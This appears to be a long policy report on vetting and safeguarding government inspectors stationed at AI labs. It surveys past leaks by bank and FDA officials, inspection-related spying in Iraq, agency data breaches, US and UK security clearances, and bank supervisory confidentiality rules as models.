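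The plans would need some changes to work at an AI lab. Companies elsewhere log who opens which files. An internal AI model can produce controlled information without anybody opening a file, so Just Security recommends logging what staff ask and what the model answers. It also recommends vetting people more thoroughly the more access they have. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about their foreign travel, contacts and finances, and the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny.

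State law makes the deeper checks difficult. A California statute requires an employer who commissions an investigative report on someone to disclose what the investigation covers and let the person request a copy. That is awkward if the employer is trying to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited that person. Just Security suggests that federal agencies keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies.

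Even if a Chinese researcher has been vetted, the lab generally has to get an individual licence for them before they can work with controlled technology. US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to access information covered by the stricter arms-export rules, so labs may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

The deemed export rule could also apply to inspectors. A British or EU official stationed at an American lab would usually count as a foreign person, so the lab might need a licence before showing them controlled technology. However, existing exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries.

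## Have officials and their agencies leaked or lost company secrets before?

Yes, though no known case involves government inspectors and an AI lab's research. US officials have passed bank secrets to a Wall Street firm and traded shares on what companies told their regulators. Hackers have taken far more. In one case, they read a bank regulator's email for almost two years. Most of the documented cases come from banking and medicine, where regulators have handled confidential company records for decades.

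### Officials who misused what they knew

The best-documented leak came from Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which was advising a mid-sized bank on a possible merger. Bansal had been the lead examiner for that bank and had signed a form that barred him from taking pay from it for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers decided that the form only kept him from dealing with the bank directly, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a judge's ruling in a related case. He joined an internal call about the bank on his first day.

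Bansal's friend Jason Gross still worked at the New York Fed. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports that Gross gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions. Gross sent them to Bansal's personal email address, and Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account.

Some of the Fed's material soon reached clients. In August Bansal emailed parts of an unpublished Fed framework for examining banks to Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who oversaw his work. Bansal called it "highly confidential" and asked Jiampietro not to pass it on. Three days later, a Goldman presentation to another bank contained passages copied or paraphrased from the framework.

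The most valuable leak may have been a spoken one. On 23 September, after dinner with former New York Fed colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro that regulators would not raise the mid-sized bank's management rating. The bank was due to hear this officially the next day, and the rating affected its chances of merger approval. Jiampietro briefed his Goldman colleagues before they met the bank's chief executive.

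Goldman caught Bansal, and there is no sign that the New York Fed noticed anything earlier. On 26 September he circulated a confidential Fed analysis during an internal conference call, which led Goldman's legal and compliance staff to investigate. Goldman fired him and Jiampietro a week later. The New York Fed fired Gross the same month and referred the matter to prosecutors, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2015).

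The two men who took the documents pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft and received light sentences. Bansal got two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, although prosecutors had argued for up to a year in prison (BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*). Gross got a year's probation (Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*).

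Goldman paid much more, including a $50 million fine from New York State's financial regulator, which also restricted some of its advisory work for three years. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined it another $36.3 million after finding that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training for handling confidential bank examination material since at least 2012. Goldman had also spent more than $7 million on legal fees and other costs by 2021. In 2022 Jiampietro agreed to a permanent ban from banking (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

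Penalties on this scale give a company a strong reason to report stolen secrets that a new employee brings. A similar rule could discourage an AI lab from hiring a former inspector for what they know about a rival, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service, which would not pay the fines.

Robert Brian Thompson, a bank examiner and senior manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, had a job even closer to that of an embedded inspector. He used what he learned to trade in the shares of financial companies, making 69 trades in seven companies between October 2020 and February 2024 for a profit of about $772,000 (Justice Department's *Former senior manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond pleads guilty*).

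The SEC's *Robert Brian Thompson* (2025) describes two of these episodes. In October 2023 Thompson saw a bank's good results early and bought $678,000 of its shares hours before the announcement. Three months later he learned that another bank was about to report unexpected loan losses of hundreds of millions of dollars and bought options that would pay out if its share price fell. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to 24 months in prison.

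Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did much the same with drug approvals. He had access to the agency's internal system for tracking new drug applications. He bought a company's shares when he saw that a decision would be good for it, and bet against them when the decision would be bad. Between July 2006 and March 2011 he made or avoided losing about $3.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*.

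The SEC (2011) alleged that he traded ahead of at least 27 announcements involving 19 companies. He used seven brokerage accounts in other people's names, including one belonging to his 84-year-old mother in China.

Investigators caught Liang by monitoring his work computer. In January 2011 the health department's inspector general installed software on it that took screenshots. On 18 January, the software recorded him opening an internal document that recommended approving an antidepressant, and within minutes accounts that he and his son controlled were buying shares in the drug's maker (Justice Department's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*). The FDA announced the approval three days later. Liang pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence.

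Liang and Thompson both filed false financial disclosure forms every year, so requiring inspectors to declare their shareholdings would not stop a dishonest one. Monitoring worked better, but only once investigators had a suspect. Liang's case also shows the risk of shared databases. If an AI inspectorate kept its findings on every lab in one system, an inspector assigned to a single company could still trade on all of them.

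Former officials can also get information from colleagues who mean no harm. In 2016 US authorities charged Gordon Johnston, a former FDA deputy director, over drug-approval information that a hedge fund manager traded on. The Securities and Exchange Commission said Johnston got it from old colleagues at the agency without telling them he worked for a hedge fund. RAPS's *Former FDA Deputy Director Charged* quotes the commission's enforcement director as saying hedge funds "made millions" from the information.

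### The Federal Reserve adviser and China

John Rogers's case is the only one of these prosecutions that involved a foreign intelligence service. Rogers was a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors until 2021. The FBI arrested him in January 2025, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to steal the Fed's trade secrets to benefit China (Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*). The secrets concerned interest rates and monetary policy, so they belonged to the Fed, not to a company.

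In the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, prosecutors said that Rogers met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China in 2017. By their account, over the following years he met the operative and his associates in hotel rooms, where he pretended to teach academic classes while passing on information the operative had asked for. They said he removed the classification markings from restricted material before emailing it to his personal account, and that he received university professorships and other financial benefits in return for his help.

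In February 2026 a jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to commit economic espionage, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported. It convicted him of making a false statement to investigators, for telling the Fed's inspector general in 2020 that he had never shared restricted information outside the Board.

In July Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months. Prosecutors had asked for five years, and the defence for no more than the nearly 18 months he had already spent in custody (South China Morning Post's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case* (2026)).

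If the prosecutors' account is roughly right, investigators did not question Rogers until about three years after he met the operative, and he was still an adviser the following year. In AI, a secret training method can become obsolete in three years. The charges then took almost five more years, so the prosecution came too late to limit the damage.

### An examiner who went public

Some officials disclose secrets because they think their own agency is too soft on the companies it oversees. Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had been assigned to Goldman Sachs, sued the New York Fed in 2013, alleging that it had fired her for refusing to change a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policies. The New York Fed (2013) asked the court to remove parts of her complaint and its attachments from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information, meaning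 the examination reports and related records that bank regulators treat as their own property.

The court dismissed her case, but she had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the radio programme This American Life broadcast some of them in 2014. The recordings gave the public a rare view of how supervisors dealt with a powerful bank. They also showed that an official can record meetings inside a company without anybody noticing. An AI lab would have reason to fear that an inspector might do the same, although the public might benefit from the recordings.

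### When governments use inspections to spy

None of the American officials above was acting on government orders. The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are the main example of a government using inspectors to collect intelligence for its own purposes.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors and much of its intelligence from member governments, especially the United States. Because Iraqi security units hid documents and equipment ahead of inspections, UNSCOM teams began intercepting the units' communications. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that helped inspectors find hidden weapons could also help a foreign government find him.

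In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence for itself. American officials acknowledged the eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspectors. In March the Post reported that, over about three years, American intelligence had placed its own agents and equipment in the UN operation, with some of the equipment hidden in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. It also reported that American intelligence had intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

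Iraq had complained about spies for years. Other governments found the complaints easy to dismiss because Iraq was also deceiving the inspectors, but some turned out to be justified. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Spying was only one reason for their absence, since Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start, but the spying helped to end UNSCOM. In 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

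The equivalent worry for an American AI lab is that the US government might use inspections for purposes other than safety. An intelligence agency would like to know early what a new model can do in a cyberattack, and might prefer that a lab's security flaws go unfixed if a rival government's systems had the same flaws. CAISI already works with the intelligence agencies and would probably need to borrow staff to run an inspectorate, as UNSCOM did. A lab based abroad would have more to fear from American inspectors, and an American lab might feel the same about European ones.

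Iran makes similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, but the evidence is much weaker. For years Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing information to Iran's enemies, particularly after assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that the attack was a political decision unrelated to the agency's findings. Nobody has publicly proved that an IAEA inspector gave secrets to Israel.

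In an earlier dispute in 2019, Iran stopped an IAEA inspector at the entrance to its Natanz enrichment plant, said a detector had found traces of explosive material on her, and cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA said it did not agree with Iran's account. Such accusations are easy to make and hard to disprove, and they give the inspected party a reason to refuse access. An AI lab that wanted to keep inspectors out could make similar accusations, so an inspectorate would need good records of what its staff had seen and copied.

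Iran's complaint that the agency's reports leak is better founded. The IAEA sends confidential reports on Iran to the governments on its 35-member board, and news agencies often publish the main findings within hours. The reports go to many people, some of whom want the findings published, so they can leak without a spy among the inspectors.

### What agencies have lost from their own systems

The most relevant breach was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank regulator that tends to post its examiners permanently at banks. Hackers broke into an administrator's account and monitored employees' email through it, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Claims Journal (2025). The breach involved more than 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators, going back to May 2023, according to a draft letter to Congress obtained by Bloomberg and cited in CyberScoop's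 *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*. The OCC noticed on 11 February 2025, some 21 months later, and cut off the access the next day. As of April 2025, the government had not publicly blamed any group or country.

The OCC's public account became more serious over time. On 26 February the OCC (2025) mentioned a "limited number" of affected accounts and said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The stolen emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks, which the agency had used in its examinations. The agency's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025).

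Banks had to decide how to respond before they knew what data the hackers had. On 15 April the OCC said it planned to contact institutions whose data the hackers had exposed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC publishes letter with details about agency data breach* (2025). Bank officials feared that the stolen correspondence described weaknesses in their cyber defences, which could make them targets for further attacks (The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*). An AI lab would have the same fear if hackers stole an inspector's notes on gaps in its monitoring.

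After a hack at the OCC, JPMorgan Chase and BNY shared less information with it electronically, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, which cites Bloomberg. Bank of America reportedly moved its data to channels it considered safer. Citigroup changed nothing, reportedly because of existing oversight conditions. A regulator that loses data can therefore also lose some of its access to companies' information, and the companies under the closest supervision may be least free to protect themselves.

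After the hack, the OCC asked the security firm Mandiant to review BankNet, its online portal for banks, and a related system for sending large files. Banks use both to share supervisory information (regreport.info's *OCC contends February security breach was limited in scope* (2025)). Ten months later, in February 2026, an outside researcher reported a flaw that affected the portal and several related systems, including the file-transfer system. The OCC had not found the flaw itself, but it handled this incident much better than the hack. It fixed the flaw the next day, took systems offline while it checked months of activity logs, and concluded that nobody except the researcher had got in and that no data had left.

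The largest government data loss of the past decade or so involved personal records, not company secrets, but it matters for anyone who plans to vet inspectors. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people and the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The background records contained people's answers on security clearance applications, including details of their debts, foreign relatives, drug use and some of their mental health history. The hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

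US officials named China as the leading suspect. The agency's inspector general had warned for years that its security was poor. A foreign intelligence service could use files like these to identify officials to bribe or blackmail. A new corps of AI inspectors would create another set of such files.

A government employee has already exposed access to an AI company's models by mistake. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Marko Elez, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had published code online that contained a private xAI key. The key let anyone who found it use about 50 of the company's models. A firm that scans public code for exposed passwords spotted it and alerted Elez. The code soon went offline, but the key reportedly still worked.

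The key gave access to the models but not to their weights, so the likely damage was small. Elez was not an AI inspector, but he had been working with sensitive databases at several federal agencies. Earlier that year, an xAI employee had also accidentally exposed a key, this one to models built for use inside Musk's companies, and it had stayed public for about two months. Carelessness with keys is common among programmers, so inspectors who write their own test code could make the same mistake.

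### How often does this happen?

No agency appears to publish the rate at which officials leak or lose company secrets. Prosecutors announce the officials they catch, but nobody counts those who leaked nothing. Many people are in a position to leak. The federal bank regulators together employ several thousand examiners, and the OCC alone supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

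For a crude estimate, suppose there are 5,000 examiners, which is probably too low. They would work 50,000 examiner-years in a decade. Three of the people above (Bansal, Gross and Thompson) misused information from the Federal Reserve's bank supervision between 2014 and 2024, which is about one prosecuted offender for every 17,000 examiner-years. At that rate, a corps of 120 AI inspectors would produce about one case every 140 years.

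That figure is much too reassuring. There are surely other bank cases, and ten times as many would reduce the interval between leaks to 14 years. Undetected leaks could matter even more. If regulators catch only one leaker in a hundred, the same 120 people would produce a leak about every 17 months. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so the estimate mainly shows that bank examiners are not constantly caught leaking.

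The rate for AI inspectors could also be higher, because what they know would be worth more to a foreign government than a bank's management rating. The known cases were also easy to detect. Thompson and Liang left trading records and Bansal shared a stolen document on a conference call, but memorising a training method leaves no such evidence.

The number of honest inspectors has little effect on the risk from hacking. The OCC breach exposed the mail of 103 people through one administrator's account, and an AI inspectorate with 45 to 120 staff could lose all of its correspondence the same way. A lab's losses would then depend on what its inspectors had put in their emails.

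## What would security clearances for inspectors achieve?

A clearance would show a lab that the government had looked into an inspector's past and was still watching for problems. It would add little legal protection for the lab's secrets, because the rules that bind a cleared person cover classified information, and almost nothing in a private AI lab is classified. Requiring clearances would also exclude some of the people best able to do the job.

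### How someone gets a clearance

The United States has three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. People need further approval to see the most sensitive intelligence, called "sensitive compartmented information", or SCI. A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified material, but they can see a particular document only if they need it for their work.

1. Sponsorship. Nobody can apply alone. A federal agency, or a company doing classified work for one, has to sponsor the person. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, recruits to intelligence agencies can start only after a conditional job offer.
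2. Questionnaire. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, which covers past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a crime.
3. Investigation. Investigators check criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret they also interview people who know the applicant, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological evaluation.
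4. Decision. An official weighs the results against 13 national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and dishonesty. A bad debt is not an automatic bar if the applicant has dealt with it responsibly.
5. Secrecy agreement. Before seeing anything classified, the person signs an agreement never to disclose it without permission. The agreement lasts for life unless the government releases them from it.
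6. Continuous vetting. Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs for as long as the person holds the clearance.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). At the end of June 2026 it stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. This should catch problems sooner, but only if someone investigates the alerts. The number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting.

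### How long it takes

DCSA's 2026 averages for employees of government contractors, as ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported them, were:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

These figures would apply most directly to private evaluators working under a government contract. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a somewhat lower average of 82 days for the investigation stage, across all DCSA cases in the high-risk group that includes Top Secret. The intelligence agencies tell recruits to expect nine to twelve months for the whole process. All of these numbers need some caution because GAO, Congress's audit office, has found the government's data on clearance times unreliable.

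If an agency had applied for an inspector's Top Secret clearance when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the inspector would have received it in December, based on the average processing time for contractors. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, suspended them worldwide and restored them.

DCSA hopes AI will shorten the wait for clearances. An official said the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

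About 80 percent of people going through vetting start work before the final decision, on a preliminary one that relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few of the most productive record checks. For high-risk positions, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days in spring 2026, though many agencies do not report the data. It would be a mistake to let inspectors who would learn algorithmic secrets start this way, even if the agency is under pressure to fill posts, because it could not undo what they had learned if the full investigation later found a problem. New inspectors could test finished models until that investigation is complete.

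### How Britain does it

The lowest British level, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, is a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, recent jobs and criminal record. The Counter-Terrorist Check adds a search of the security service's records. The Security Check also covers finances and allows regular access to Secret material. Developed Vetting, which includes a long and intrusive interview, allows regular access to Top Secret material.

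The UK AI Security Institute, CAISSI's British counterpart, has asked for fairly little vetting. In its 2025 job advertisements, it required the baseline check, strongly preferred people eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check, and said it would specify when a job needed more. The institute tests leading labs' models before release, so the British government evidently thinks that much of this work does not need Secret-level vetting. Embedded inspectors would see more than those testers do and might need more vetting.

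The British system also depends more on residence than on citizenship. Applicants are usually expected to have lived in the country for five years for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that investigators have a record to examine. A Canadian researcher who has lived in London for five years can often pass the Security Check, while the same researcher in San Francisco cannot get a US clearance.

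### The gap between clearances and trade secrets

Executive Order 13526, the main US rule on classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. Disclosure must also be likely to damage national security. A training method that a lab's engineers developed with the company's money does not meet the first condition, however useful it would be to a foreign military.

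A cleared inspector who described that method to a friend would therefore not violate classification law or the lifelong secrecy agreement, though other laws, including those on trade secrets, might apply. Britain has a similar gap, since its Official Secrets Act 1989 covers fields such as intelligence, defence and international relations, which would not normally include a company's research.

The clearance would still give the government some leverage. The US guideline on handling protected information covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so an inspector who leaked a lab's methods could lose the clearance. That threat is serious for an inspector who wants a career in national security, but much weaker for one about to take a job at a lab for several times the salary.

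Some inspectors would also need clearances to see the government's own secrets. Judging whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires people who know how the weapons work, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic test for this ability. Intelligence agencies may also know which labs foreign spies are targeting, and they could share that only with cleared inspectors.

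### Ways to close the gap

The simplest step would be to classify the inspectors' own reports. Because the government would have produced them, they could be classified if a leak would harm national security. Classified reports would have to stay on classified networks, so a break-in to ordinary agency email like the one at the OCC should expose much less. However, a lab's managers would need clearances to read a classified report on their own company, and without them would struggle to fix the problems it described. Any lab method described in a report would also remain unclassified on the lab's own servers.

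The government could instead restrict the research. It may soon do this for cryptography, where AI systems have become good at finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects online communication and payments. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, is considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA also wants to see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at its request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

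Sam Altman supports the government's right to decide who sees what in code-breaking, which he called a "huge national security issue". But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think the controls would hurt national security. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and another said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

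Code-breaking is one of the easiest cases for such a rule, because the NSA has obvious expertise and the harm is easy to explain. If the rule causes this much trouble there, extending it to training methods in general would be much harder.

Nuclear law offers a more complete model. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design and the production of nuclear material as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to classify it. Congress could create a similar category for information such as the weights and training methods of models above some level of capability. An inspector who leaked it would then break the law, whatever the lab's own rules were.

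The category would also cover everyone else, including the thousands of lab employees who work with this information. Those who could not get clearances would have to stop working with it. Some of the information is already public, as are the weights of strong models such as Kimi K3. Courts have never fully tested the nuclear version of this category. In 1979 the government got a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

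A less well-known nuclear category, "Safeguards Information", looks more useful. It covers the security arrangements of nuclear plants, such as guards, alarms and weak points. It is unclassified, and much of it belongs to private companies, but the law still penalises unauthorised disclosure. People who handle it need a work reason and a background check that includes an FBI criminal history search, but not a clearance. An AI version could cover a lab's unfixed security flaws and monitoring gaps, which are close equivalents. It would be a poor fit for algorithmic secrets, because staff have to discuss those freely to do their jobs.

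The last option is to vet inspectors without clearing them. The government already does this for "public trust" positions, in which an abuse of power would damage confidence in the government but not national security. The investigation for a high-risk public trust job is similar to the one for Top Secret, so an agency could get most of the screening without giving inspectors access to classified material. But only about 54 percent of people in non-sensitive public trust positions were in continuous vetting by mid-2026, so an inspectorate using this option would need to make sure its own staff were enrolled.

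The agency could add a secrecy agreement that explicitly covers the labs' information. The Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the review his agreement required. The government took his profits even though it did not argue in court that the book contained classified information. An agreement with AI inspectors could likewise cover more than classified material, although it would have to preserve their legal right to report wrongdoing. This seems the best option for most inspectors because it needs no new classification scheme and does not restrict the labs' own researchers.

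### What vetting catches and what it misses

Clearance investigators look for a history of lying and for anything that would make a person easy to bribe or blackmail. Cleared people also have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and investigators can check their accounts against these reports. This should make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place its own person in an inspectorate, which is the most damaging possibility for a lab.

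Vetting is much better at finding past problems than at predicting what a person with a clean record will do later. Thompson at the Richmond Fed and Liang at the FDA committed crimes that their jobs made possible. Investigators would have learned little about either of them from a debt check before they were hired.

Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he gave journalists a huge collection of documents about US surveillance in 2013. He worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. A House committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. He said he acted because he thought the surveillance was wrong, a motive that a credit check would not reveal. An AI inspector who became convinced that a lab was hiding a danger might reason in the same way.

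Snowden's vetting was also poor. A government review found that investigators who re-examined him in 2011 had not properly followed up an earlier security violation, and had learned little from anyone who knew him apart from his mother and girlfriend. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, the private firm that did the work, of sending the government at least 665,000 investigations without fully reviewing them. An agency that rushed a new group of inspectors through vetting would risk the same failures.

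Jack Teixeira's case reflects worse on the clearance system, because the warning signs were visible. His high school suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, and police at first refused him a firearms licence because of the incident. He still got a Top Secret clearance in 2021 as an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

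An Air Force inquiry found that members of Jack Teixeira's unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had not fully reported it. His supervisors had told him to stop taking notes on it, but he kept his access. He apparently leaked classified documents to impress his friends, not for money or for a foreign government.

Snowden and Teixeira both had clearances and could access far more information than their jobs required. Their cases show that once a cleared person is inside, safety depends on how much they can copy and on whether colleagues act when something looks wrong. The cases do not show that clearances are useless, since more than four million Americans have had them in recent years and nobody can count the leaks prevented when investigators turned people down.

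### The cost in recruits

Non-citizens cannot get a US clearance, apart from a limited authorisation for particular needs. The 70 percent figure from Just Security overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because it includes Americans who studied overseas and immigrants who have since become citizens. No company publishes how many of its researchers are non-citizens.

A clearance requirement may only modestly shrink the pool of candidates for government inspector jobs, because most federal jobs already require citizenship. It would do far more harm to private evaluators, who can hire anyone with the right to work, and the most harm to the labs.

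Citizens may find the process off-putting too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, describes several obstacles:

- Obtaining Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months and often a year or more.
- Some agencies have almost no tolerance for past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago. The study thinks this will put off people from Silicon Valley in particular.
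- When cleared staff change agencies, the new agency can take weeks or months to accept the clearance they already have.
- Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the person can do little useful work.

Money is a smaller problem. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 120 inspectors would cost at least $600,000, or about 6 percent of CAISSI's annual budget.

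The institute's main remedy for a crisis is a reserve corps of experts who go through vetting in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. This would work less well for inspection, because many of the reservists would work for the labs, and no lab would welcome a rival's employee as its inspector. An agency could still start clearing likely recruits before it had posts for them.

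### Who wants cleared people in the labs

Most of the public support is for giving clearances to lab staff, with inspectors included as people those staff could talk to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes setting levels of access to a lab's most advanced internal models according to need and, potentially, clearance. Labs would share critical information about those models with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists personnel security among the things a national programme would need to protect American AI systems from the most capable states. ClearanceJobs, which advertises cleared jobs and so has an interest in there being more of them, goes further and argues that an AI programme cannot be secure unless cleared professionals build and monitor it.

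Just Security proposes graded vetting of lab staff that borrows from the clearance guidelines but does not require actual clearances. It strongly opposes treating every foreigner as a risk, arguing that researchers who feel unwelcome will go elsewhere, including to China. Before the president's executive order of June 2026, administration officials reportedly suggested barring foreign employees from the labs' most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

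Clearances would also not address one of Washington's main complaints about the current evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the companies they test. Clearance investigators check whether somebody is loyal to the United States and hard to blackmail, so an evaluator with a spouse at one lab and friends at another could easily pass.

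## How does bank supervision keep examination findings confidential, and would its rules fit AI labs?

Examiners' findings about a US bank are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator. The bank can share them with its directors, its lawyers and a few others, but it needs the regulator's permission to tell anyone else.

An AI inspectorate could borrow many of the bank confidentiality rules. Secrecy makes sense for a security flaw that a lab has not fixed yet, because publicity would mainly help attackers. It makes less sense for evidence that a model is dangerous, since most of the people at risk are outside the company and would want to know. Two of the three main federal bank regulators proposed loosening their own confidentiality rules in 2026.

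### What counts, and who owns it

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define confidential supervisory information to include non-public material that the Fed creates or obtains while supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from it. Examination reports, supervisory assessments and letters between examiners and the bank count. If a bank manager writes a memo quoting an examiner's criticism, that part of the memo counts too.

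A document that the bank wrote for its own business and keeps in its own files falls outside the rules, as long as it reveals nothing about supervision, but the copy in the Fed's files is confidential supervisory information. Under the rule proposed in the OCC (2026) notice of August, a business plan can likewise be confidential in the regulator's hands but not in the bank's. Final enforcement orders are also outside the rules, because other laws require regulators to publish them.

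The OCC's current rules, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, use a broader term, "non-public OCC information", and are stricter in one respect. Recipients may not copy this information or take it off the premises without the OCC's permission.

Because the Fed claims ownership of the information, its rule applies to anyone who holds it, however they got it, whereas a confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it. Holders may not pass the information on without written permission from the Fed's general counsel. A newspaper with a leaked report would have strong constitutional defences, so in practice the rule mostly binds banks, their advisers and officials.

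In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids financial regulators to disclose confidential information they have received, but a firm that supplied information about itself can consent to its release. An American bank can't consent to the release of an examiner's finding, because the finding doesn't belong to the bank.

### Whom a bank may tell

Under the Fed's rules, a bank may share findings with its own directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates, when it has a business reason. Affiliates are companies that control the bank, that the bank controls, or that have the same parent. The bank may also share findings with its lawyers and auditors.

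Other contractors, such as consultants and technology suppliers, may see a finding if they need it for their work and agree in writing to protect it. The bank must keep a record of what it tells them. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), which introduced the current text, dropped a requirement for prior approval in these cases.

Banks may not share examination findings with customers, small shareholders, journalists or insurers. Some insurers used to ask banks for their supervisory ratings before selling liability cover for directors and officers. In 2005 the federal regulators warned banks that handing over the ratings was illegal.

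### What a litigant can get

A shareholder who sues a bank after its share price collapses will often want the examiners' reports. Under the Fed's rules, the shareholder has to write to the Fed's general counsel with a narrow description of the documents, explain why they matter to the case and why other evidence would not be enough, and promise to seek a court order protecting them. The general counsel may agree only if the shareholder's need is substantial and outweighs the need for confidentiality. The OCC applies a similar test, generally wants the lawsuit to be under way, and aims to answer within 60 days.

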